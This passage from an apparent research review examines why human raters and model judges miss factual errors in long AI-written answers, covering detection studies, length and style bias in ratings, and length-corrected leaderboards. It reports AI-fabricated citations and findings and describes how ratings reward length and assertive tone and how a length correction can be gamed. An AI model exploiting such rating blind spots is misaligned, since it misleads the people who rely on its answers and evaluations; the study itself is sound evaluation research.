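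The experts marked about 1,800 passages, many of them for false assumptions in the question, irrelevant material, omissions, or unhelpful examples or links rather than for factual errors. They gave both kinds of answers high scores for factual accuracy and lower ones for completeness and references. One factual error was the statement that uranium is a fairly rare element. Of the passages marked as factually wrong, 42% were only a phrase, 45% were a sentence, and 13% were longer, so an expert looking for errors often has to notice a few wrong words in an otherwise sound sentence.

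The experts preferred GPT-4's answer in 81% of cases. On a subset that more than one of them judged, their agreement ranged from almost none in physics to moderate in law. Sachdeva and colleagues reviewed the passages that their experts had marked but did not measure how many errors the experts had missed, so HaluQuestQA gives no detection rate. If its experts missed errors as often as the medical readers did, the high accuracy scores overstate how accurate the answers were.

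Researchers can measure what experts overlook by planting errors in known places. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact*, using long research reports written by AI systems. They recruited PhD-level specialists, each with at least one peer-reviewed publication in the area. The specialists proposed research questions and chose the reports they felt most confident about. They then judged a sample of claims from each report without an AI checker. A quarter of the items were hidden tests, and the specialists knew that their full payment depended on passing them.

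The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%, because four-fifths of them contained a planted error. The published accuracy doesn't separate true claims from false ones, but it implies that the specialists caught between 51% of the planted errors, if they judged every true claim correctly, and 76%, if they got every true claim wrong.

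Either figure is well above the medical readers' 20%, but the tasks were very different. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to judge whether each selected claim was true, so the specialists could not pass over any of them. Even so, people working in their own fields, with money at stake, accepted at least a quarter of the planted errors. Their accuracy reached 90.9% only after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI systems that disputed the existing verdicts.

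### Two reports whose errors passed review

Documents that consulting firms prepare for clients or for publication should get more scrutiny than a chatbot's answer. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte about a system for enforcing welfare rules. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025, in Fortune) reported that the document cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

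Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem when he came across a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title lay outside her field. The department, DEWR, did not find the errors itself. A senior official there wrote to Deloitte to demand an explanation after a journalist passed on an academic's concerns.

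Deloitte replaced the report with a version that removed the false references and disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, but it maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. It also refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to the trade publication CFO Dive.

The case is good evidence that fabricated references can reach publication in an expensive professional report, but weaker evidence about what careful reviewers miss. Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology to the department that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Nobody has established how closely the department's own staff read the report before publishing it.

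A report from KPMG, another large professional services firm, stayed online for longer. KPMG published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI* in October 2025 and had withdrawn it by mid-June 2026. The bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service complained to the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI incorrectly (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had identified the inaccuracies and attributed them to AI. KPMG was still investigating in June, and *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) described the use of AI only as apparent.

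UBS and the other organisations could recognise the errors because they knew their own systems, just as Rudge knew his colleague's field. Most readers of either report lacked that knowledge and would have had to look up the claims.

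## Why readers pass over errors in detailed text

Readers can miss a false claim because checking it takes too long, they know too little to doubt it, or they didn't read it carefully. They may also stop expecting errors after a long run of true claims, or trust the answer because of its general quality or confident style. Several of these causes usually operate at once, so researchers have to vary one and hold the others constant to measure its effect. Most experiments that do this used short texts, single questions or pictures, so their results may not hold for long answers.

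### The cost of checking

One person would need two hours to check the invented cholera answer, or half an hour for each of its four errors. If only 1% of claims were false, finding each error would take five hours on average. A rater who spends seven minutes comparing two answers can't check nearly this thoroughly, and one who is paid a fixed fee per answer would earn less per hour by trying.

If people skip checking because it takes effort, they should trust false text less when evidence is easier to get. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of text from a language model, some of it genuine and some containing minor or major falsehoods. One group saw search results with the text, another could run its own searches, and a control group had neither. Both search groups rated the false text as less accurate than the control group did. This is fairly direct evidence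 that the effort of checking matters. But readers may have rated a passage lower without finding the false claim in it, and the search results may also have prompted them to be suspicious.

Raters who can't check everything may instead judge what is easy to see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for signs of this in ratings of 900 texts, most of them written by four models of the time and the rest by people. The texts summarized news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

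The workers who marked errors agreed least about factual ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, which anyone can recognize without looking anything up.

Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score when the other kinds stayed the same. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors had a much smaller effect, as did inconsistencies, in which a text misrepresents information from the request. Four other kinds of error had no effect in the regression, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts.

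The scorers may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and cared more about other things. The regression also tends to underestimate the effect of any error that people mark unreliably, because a marked error that isn't real gives scorers no reason to lower the score. So the regression is good evidence that an overall score contains little information about factual errors, but weak evidence that the effort of checking is the reason.

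### Lack of knowledge

Some errors are invisible to anyone who doesn't already know the subject. In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper, and the summary stated that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, a 2018 study of poetry workshops about environmental change that did not look at memory or contain that figure. Illingworth (2026) points out in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the summary was well written and the precise percentage made it look checked. A reader of someone else's paper could not have spotted the invention from the summary alone. This is only an anecdote, but Rudge and UBS also relied on prior knowledge to catch the errors in the consulting firms' reports.

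Readers can miss errors because they fail to use what they know. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' test accepted at least a quarter of the planted errors, even though they were working in their own fields. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this failure since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson's *From Words to Meaning* asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The effect persisted when people were warned that some questions contained a mistake. It also persisted when they read the questions aloud, which showed that they hadn't simply skipped the name.

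Readers overlook a wrong name only when it is similar enough to the right one. Hardly anyone accepts a question about Nixon's ark, but Moses is easily mistaken for Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received instructions from God. Readers may also miss the cholera answer's false claim that Pasteur isolated the bacterium, even if they know it was Koch, because both men were famous nineteenth-century microbiologists.

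Even experts overlook some errors in their own field. In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions with false details, such as which US state the forty-niners searched for oil (they were searching for gold). The students overlooked fewer false details in their own field than in the other one, but they still missed some, even when the researchers had bolded and underlined the false words.

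These experiments isolate the failure well because the researchers could confirm that people knew the right answer. It is less certain that the finding applies to long answers. Someone answering a question concentrates on finding the answer and may pay little attention to the premise, whereas a rater looking for errors has no other task. But the rater has dozens of claims to get through. The Moses experiments therefore make it likely that well-informed readers overlook some errors they could have corrected, but they don't measure what share of missed errors this explains.

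### Skimming

Skimming is the most obvious explanation for missed errors in long text, though there is little direct evidence for it. Even in ordinary reading, people look directly at only about 85% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, and about 35% of function words, such as "of" and "the", according to Rayner's review *Eye Movements in Reading and Information Processing* (1998). A careful reader therefore usually looks at errors such as the wrong scientist's name or a wrong death toll, but a hurried reader may skip whole lines.

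Eye-tracking could help show whether people miss errors in model answers because they skim. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they read pairs of answers and chose the better one. People read the answers they preferred differently from those they rejected. However, the researchers chose answers that suited their display and studied preferences, not errors, so the recordings don't show whether people skip false claims. A better test would plant errors in long answers and record whether readers who missed an error had looked at it. Skimming would be the likely cause if they hadn't, but something else would have to explain the miss if they had, as it must have for many of the people who read "Moses" aloud.

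If skimming were a major cause, people should also find fewer errors as texts get longer. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a test of critical thinking. In one question, for example, the model had to decide whether an argument about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each answer gave step-by-step reasoning and then a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers had reversed the conclusion in seven of the answers and left the reasoning intact. They then sorted the answers into three groups by length and estimated how often people judged them correctly:

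| Length of answer | Wrong answers that people rejected (95% interval) | Correct answers that people accepted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 71% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be best. However, the intervals for wrong answers overlap, and the seven wrong answers were spread across three groups, an average of only two or three per group. One or two unusually easy questions could therefore have produced the peak at medium length. The more reliable finding is that people often accepted wrong conclusions. For short and long wrong answers, even the top of the interval for the rejection rate is below the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

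The experiment is weak evidence about factual errors buried in long answers. The texts ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the longest was half the length of the cholera answer. Every error was in the conclusion, the most prominent part of such a text. A reader could also catch it without outside knowledge, because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning. One participant noticed this and commented that "there is a switch at the end". Nothing in the cholera answer contradicts its claim that about 1,200 people died, so a reader would have to look up the true figure. Finally, nearly half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, whereas most claims in a typical long answer are true.

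### The rarity of errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

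Some of these misses may have been slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous response, and most of the effect disappeared. People had got used to pressing the "no" key and sometimes pressed it too quickly.

Slips of this kind are less likely to explain the results from real radiologists. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's normal screening work, where fewer than 1% of cases are cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

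A model from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out signals from noise, shows why the rarity of errors can strongly affect even a careful reader. Suppose each claim causes some doubt, and the reader flags a claim when the doubt passes a threshold. To make the fewest mistakes, the reader should flag a claim only if that much doubt is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, where p is the share of claims that are false. This ratio is 1 when half of the claims are false, 9 when 10% are, and 99 when 1% are.

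Suppose also that doubt follows a normal distribution for both true and false claims, with the average for false claims 1.5 standard deviations higher. The reader then gets these results:

| Share of claims that are false | Errors the reader finds | True claims the reader wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 10% | 24% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1% | under 0.01% |

The reader's ability to tell true claims from false ones is the same in every row, and only the threshold for flagging a claim changes. In the middle row, the reader misses three-quarters of the errors, although two-thirds of the flags are right. Similarly, Cecil and Freedman's medical readers found about a fifth of the faulty sections but were usually right when they flagged one. They may have been too reluctant to object, as well as too poorly informed.

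In the model, a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. A reader who considers a missed error nine times worse than a false alarm should use a lower threshold for flagging claims. That reader would find 77% of the errors even when only 10% of claims are false, but would also wrongly flag 23% of the true claims. In the cholera answer, that would mean about eight false alarms for three real errors.

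The visual search experiments did not involve reading. Each picture contained at most one tool, and participants had to give a verdict on every picture, whereas a rater can pass over a claim without judging it. Raters also don't know the true error rate and have to guess it from experience. Still, the effect has appeared in both laboratory volunteers and trained professionals, so it would be surprising if readers of long answers were exempt. If it applies to them, they will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models become more accurate.

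### First impressions of the whole

Readers form a general opinion of an answer, and this opinion can influence how they judge its details. Hosking and colleagues found evidence of this by accident, in a test of whether workers were paying attention. In some pairs of texts, one was the same model's response to a different request. Workers rated these mismatched texts lower than the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

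A text paired with the wrong request should lose marks for relevance, but its facts are no less accurate. Although the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, workers marked the mismatched texts as containing more factual errors and contradicting themselves more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers decided early on that a response was bad and then assumed it contained errors.

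The workers may instead have misunderstood the instructions. Someone who asks about one product and reads a description of another may call the description false because it is false about the product they asked for. The workers did not mark the mismatched texts down for repetition, refusal or formatting, so a bad impression, if that was the cause, affected only some of their judgments. This pattern makes sense if impressions matter most where facts are hard to check, but it would also fit if the workers misunderstood two of the criteria.

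Also, the experiment showed only that people report extra errors in a text that seems bad. Raters of long answers more often face a text that seems good but contains real errors. A good impression plausibly hides those errors, but the experiment doesn't show this. If it does hide them, the order of claims in an answer would make the problem worse. The opening of a model-written biography is usually its most accurate part, so a reader who knows the subject will form a first impression from true claims.

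### Confident and fluent style

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence more directly by giving models hidden instructions about how to write. One instruction told the model to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it were very knowledgeable, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. A third asked for simple language and a fourth for complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, this time in 1,500 texts, and other workers confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

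Changing the tone could also change the number of real errors, so Hosking and colleagues estimated the true rates by carefully marking 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. They left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of texts to 24% when the model had to sound uncertain. The crowdworkers found factual errors in fewer texts than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

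This experiment bears more directly on missed errors than the others on style, but it has weaknesses. The researchers made the reference judgments themselves and acknowledge that these are not strictly unbiased. They compared the share of texts marked as wrong, which can hide a mix of missed errors and false alarms. The assertive and cautious texts also differed in content as well as tone. An experiment that completely isolated the effect of confidence would have to keep every claim the same and change only the wording around it.

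By contrast, there was no sign that complex, technical language by itself hid errors. The crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, even though the researchers found fewer in the complex texts.

Assertive texts also received higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although better texts may simply sound more assertive. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model whose developers used preference scores differently. Hosking and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

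Results on other aspects of style are mixed. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found in an experiment that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar thinks this is because a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question. But Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, tested 606 people and found that neither humanlike wording nor statements of uncertainty significantly changed their trust. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's false output when the chatbot was polite.

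These results don't necessarily conflict, because friendliness, politeness and confidence are different things. Trust in a chatbot is also an indirect measure of whether someone will notice a false claim. The evidence that assertive wording hides errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that a warm or humanlike manner does.

Fluency, or how easily a reader can process a sentence, can affect belief even when the words stay the same. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. Only the color differed, so content and tone can't explain the effect, but the statements were isolated facts that most people would not have known.

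Applying the color finding to well-written prose requires an inference. If it holds, fluency would make readers somewhat more willing to believe every sentence in a model's answer, since the false sentences are usually as smooth as the true ones. A human author who is unsure of a fact may write about it vaguely or awkwardly, which can prompt an attentive reader to check it. The passage about Pasteur in the cholera answer has no vague or awkward wording to alert the reader.

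## Giving one rating to the whole answer: what length and detail earn

A rater who gives a long answer one score, or picks the better of two, weighs accuracy against how fully the answer covers the question and how clearly it explains. Coverage and clarity are easy to see just by reading, but an error lowers the rating only if the rater notices it. In Cecil and Freedman's study, a single reader found only about a fifth of the faulty sections. Raters therefore give full credit for extra detail without lowering the score for most of the errors that come with it.

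### The price of an error nobody notices

Suppose a rater awards one point for each claim they believe and takes off ten for each error they notice. The rater compares the cholera answer, which makes 40 claims, four of them false, with a plainer answer that makes 20 claims, all true. The plainer answer scores 20. If the rater noticed all four errors, the cholera answer would score 36 − 40 = −4.

Now suppose the rater has a 20% chance of noticing each error. If the rater notices none, the cholera answer scores 40, because the rater gives each false claim a point as if it were true. If the rater notices one, the answer scores 39 − 10 = 29 and still wins. It loses only if the rater notices two or more, so it wins 82% of the time, even though the rater considers an error ten times as important as a true claim.

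The same arithmetic shows when adding a claim raises the expected score. If the claim has a probability q of being false, adding it changes the expected score from a rater who catches a fifth of errors by 1 − 2.2q, which is an increase if q is below 45%. For a rater who catches every error, the change is 1 − 11q, which is an increase only if q is below 9%. About 11% of the claims that GPT-4o added between 200 and 500 words in Zhao and colleagues' biographies were unsupported. If all the unsupported claims were false, the extra text would clearly raise the score from the first rater and slightly lower it from the second.

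Raters don't score answers this mechanically, and a single error may make some of them distrust the whole text. Experiments are needed to measure how much raters lower their ratings for errors.

### Three major errors against fifty extra words

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared how errors and length affect an answer's rating. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in twelve ways, and edited the results by hand to make sure each answer had the intended flaws. The answers were about 100 or about 50 words long. Some had no errors, some had minor or major factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. A minor error was typically a wrong number or an invented name. Major errors were obvious. For example, one answer on stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

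377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of answer types on every question, in both orders. Twenty other people judged 200 of the same comparisons. Wu and Aji call them experts, but selected them for having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not for knowing the subjects.

They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains or loses points with each comparison. If kinds A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), A's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)), counting a tie as half a win.

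| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words, no errors | 1091 | 1162 |
| 100 words, one minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| 100 words, about three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| 100 words, about three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| 50 words, no errors | 970 | 1029 |
| 50 words, about three major factual errors | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated the longer answer, which had three major errors, above the shorter answer, which had none. By the formula, their ratings mean the longer answer would win 58% of the time. Experts rated the shorter answer higher, and by their ratings the longer one would win only 31% of the time.

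Crowdworkers and experts valued length about equally, but experts penalized errors more. If neither answer had errors, crowdworkers would prefer a 100-word answer to a 50-word one 67% of the time, and experts would 68% of the time. If both answers were 100 words long, experts would prefer one with no errors to one with three major errors 83% of the time, but crowdworkers would only 59% of the time. Crowdworkers therefore gave more weight to 50 extra words than to the removal of three major errors.

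Crowdworkers also rated the 100-word answers with major errors (1025) about the same as accurate ones with bad grammar (1015), while the experts rated the accurate ones much higher (1108, compared with 892 for those with major errors).

Lack of knowledge can't explain much of this, since people don't need to look up whether ten cups of coffee a day relieves stress. Many crowdworkers may have read carelessly. They had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice, while the experts took about two minutes per comparison, and careless choices would move every rating towards 1000. Asking about accuracy separately barely helped. Crowdworkers then rated the accuracy of short answers at 963 for those with no errors and 955 for those with major ones.

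The experts' ratings are rough, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. All the answers were also much shorter than the cholera answer, so the experiment can't show whether a third hundred words would raise a rating as much as a second fifty.

### Choosing between real answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied errors that a model made on its own. They gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They labelled the answers sentence by sentence and found that 52% of the answers contained errors and 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material.

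Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human answers that Stack Overflow users had accepted. The researchers formatted both the same way. Participants had 20 minutes, could search the web and run the code, and completed about five of the eight questions each. When a ChatGPT answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve blamed the comprehensive, easy-to-read explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the study found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking a wrong answer.

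Even so, the programmers preferred the human answer in 65% of the 56 pairs they rated. On average, they gave the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, so they noticed much of the difference. Being able to run the code probably helped, and someone rating an answer about cholera has no similar way to check it.

The study's best-known figure is that when participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% of these choices would have been wrong if participants had seen all eight questions equally often and ignored correctness. The results don't suggest that participants chose ChatGPT more readily when it was right, but about 20 choices are too few to be sure. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because human and ChatGPT answers differ in many other ways.

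Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analyzed a larger sample of about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They had GPT-4 Turbo score both answers in each pair on 29 properties, including friendliness, clarity, and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors, and measured length by counting words. They then used a regression to estimate how much each property changed an answer's chance of winning when the other 28 were equal.

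Answers with fewer minor errors won 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if voters were indifferent to those errors. Answers with fewer moderate errors won 52% of the time, and those with fewer severe errors won 63%. Factual errors likewise had only a modest weight in Hosking and colleagues' regression on overall scores.

These estimates are probably somewhat too low. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the errors, and when four of the researchers checked its work, they agreed with 85% of the errors it listed. Voters can't respond to errors that aren't there, so wrong labels push the estimates towards 50%. The regression's starting assumption that most properties matter little also pushes them towards 50%. Neither problem is likely to hide a strong dislike of moderate errors, though.

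The results also varied by type of question. On knowledge questions, voters most rewarded the absence of severe errors, followed by length. On requests for advice, they most rewarded rich information and length, and having fewer minor errors was among the three properties that counted least. In many categories, including knowledge questions, voters also disliked answers that admitted their limits. They may therefore penalize an answer both for leaving out a doubtful date and for telling the user about the omission.

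### Dense answers and long lists of references

The models in these three studies date from 2023, and their errors were often cruder than those of current models. Most recent work on human raters has used other designs, so it extends the older findings more than it replicates them. Cecil and Freedman's 2026 study is the closest to a replication, and in it the correlation between average ratings and the share of faulty sections was only −0.39.

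In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. They tended to treat an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, and they rarely objected to irrelevant material. On one question about the rights of bus passengers, the answers ranged from 386 words to Gemini's 1,551, and the researchers judged that quality did not rise in proportion to length.

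The questions in the last round were about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini's answer was right that there was no such charter, but it then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers considered this list speculative and misleading, and none of the evaluators reported the problem.

This evidence is thin. All three evaluators belonged to the six-person research team and knew the purpose of the experiment. The paper reports a "correlation" between depth and satisfaction but gives no statistic for it, and its text and overview table differ on which four chatbots the team tested. The evaluators were inconsistent, sometimes marking an answer down even though its references were sound. The study is useful for describing how attentive people can go wrong, but not for estimating how often.

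Oliveira and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer answers raised people's confidence regardless of quality. A rater who trusts an answer more has less reason to look for errors in it, though confidence in an answer isn't the same as a rating.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

Evaluators are sometimes right to prefer a longer answer. If a reader asks what caused an outbreak and how it ended, an answer that covers only the cause is incomplete. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, studied how much considerations like completeness matter to experts. They hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between pairs of answers and explain each choice in a paragraph. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, several times as long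 as CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators.

Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written about WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of web pages. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice for specialists in 12 cases and for crowdworkers in 6. So people with time and knowledge give accuracy more weight, although the two groups worked on different questions, and evaluators who mention accuracy may still misjudge it.

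The crowdworkers picked the longer answer 52% of the time when a person had written one of the two and 57% when WebGPT had written both. The specialists picked it 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers prefer shorter answers, and the crowdworkers did give conciseness as a deciding reason more often. But the crowdworkers' choices don't support that conclusion. They suggest that some raters favor longer answers only weakly, not that they prefer shorter ones.

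The specialists may prefer longer answers because they value completeness. One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The specialist chose an answer that gave both a hormonal and an environmental cause over one that offered a single theory, and noted that both answers left out genetics.

That choice also shows how credit for completeness can go to a doubtful claim. The winning answer's environmental cause was that the sides of the head get less sun, which is not an established reason for this pattern of hair loss. The rater still gave it full credit when counting that answer's two causes against the other's one.

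### Taking length out of a ranking

Developers have reason to worry about length, because models trained on people's ratings tend to write longer answers. Since 2024, several public rankings have used regression to estimate how much length contributes to a model's wins and subtract that amount.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a test in which models answer 805 prompts and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The judge is a model, but the method works equally well with human votes. It has four steps:

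1. Collect the judge's verdicts on the model's answers, along with the lengths of both answers in each pair.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the chance of winning from the sum of three terms: the model's general strength, the difference in length, and how hard the prompt is for the baseline. The logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the sum x into a probability.
3. Set the length term to zero, as if both answers had been equally long.
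4. Recalculate the chance of winning on every prompt and average the results.

The length term is φ × tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is a weight the regression estimates. The tanh function levels off, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds little.

Suppose a model has a strength of −0.2 and a φ of 0.8, its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the prompt term is zero. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. Adding the strength gives 0.41, which corresponds to a win rate of 60%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the win rate is 45%, so the model's apparent lead over the baseline comes entirely from its longer answers.

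The correction removed much of the reward for wordiness. Dubois and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4 had an uncorrected win rate of 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, the two figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Some of the effect remained. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that changing only the requested length could still move another model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

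Correcting for length can also create a new loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, except those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The plain win rate was 3.7%, since most of the answers were now useless. The corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression treated the losses as an effect of shortness and removed them. Limiting the size of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

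In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for human votes, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The usual ranking gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two models' strengths, just as a reward model predicts preferences from the difference between two scores. The correction, called style control, adds four terms to the prediction, for differences between the answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The corrected ranking uses only the models' strengths.

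The length difference is a proportion of the two answers' combined length in tokens (words or pieces of words). A gap of 20 tokens is 2% of the total for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33% for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. It still did in April 2025, when *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. The weight for length was 0.238, and the largest formatting weight was 0.029. These weights are probably for a difference of one standard deviation. If so, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time, all else equal. Tone had a smaller effect than length, and cheerful answers did slightly better than neutral ones.

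Other companies have adopted the practice. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a ranking that is based on users' preferences and controls for style.

### Why a corrected score doesn't measure truth

Suppose someone changes the death toll in the cholera answer from 1,200 to the correct 616. The answer keeps its formatting and practically the same length, and unless a voter notices the difference, it gets the same votes. The regression uses only the votes, the style measurements and the identities of the models and prompts, so it then produces the same corrected score for both versions. Adding more measures of style doesn't help, because they don't depend on whether the figure is true.

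The corrected rating still reflects everything else that voters liked, including clear explanations, good coverage and false claims that they believed. The correction can also remove credit that an answer deserved. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang note that their analysis is observational and that length may go together with real quality, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step. If voters choose longer answers partly because they are more complete, the regression attributes some of the value of completeness to length and subtracts it.

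Dubois and colleagues tested their correction by comparing the corrected ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which is good evidence that the corrected test predicts human votes better. But they acknowledge that Arena's users may attend to surface features instead of qualities that are hard to measure, such as factuality, so the higher correlation isn't evidence of greater factual accuracy.

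In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowdworkers' votes were a poor indicator of which answer was true even when both answers were the same length, so a perfect length correction would not fix the problem. By the crowdworkers' ratings, an error-free answer would beat one with three major errors only 59% of the time at 100 words and 55% at 50 words.

A regression can account for accuracy only if the claims have already been checked. Li, Zhou and colleagues could estimate how errors affected votes because GPT-4 Turbo had first looked for errors in every answer, so their estimates are only as reliable as its error detection.

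## Asking a language model to grade the whole answer

Evaluators often use model judges where they can't afford human graders, because the models are fast and cheap. The evaluator writes a prompt with instructions, the question and the answer, and the judge returns a score, a choice between two answers, or a list of errors. A judge's chance of catching a buried error depends on the model used, the evidence in the prompt, the kind of verdict requested, and how much text the judge grades at once.

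### What the judge can compare the answer with

A judge that sees only the question and answer has to rely on what it learned in training. An evaluator can also give it a reference answer known to be correct, give it source documents, or let it search the web, as OpenAI did for its GPT-5 system card.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave judges the same text with and without its source. In one case, an AI assistant had retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When given the passages, it pointed out that one quoted $100 to $300 per square foot. More runs without the passages would hardly have helped, because nothing in the reply's wording reveals the error.

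On a larger set of labelled claims, three judges scored 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it, where guessing would score 50%. Having the source mattered far more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. These tests count a conflict with the source as an error, so judges without the source were bound to do badly. But a judge of the cholera answer may well know from training that Koch isolated the bacterium.

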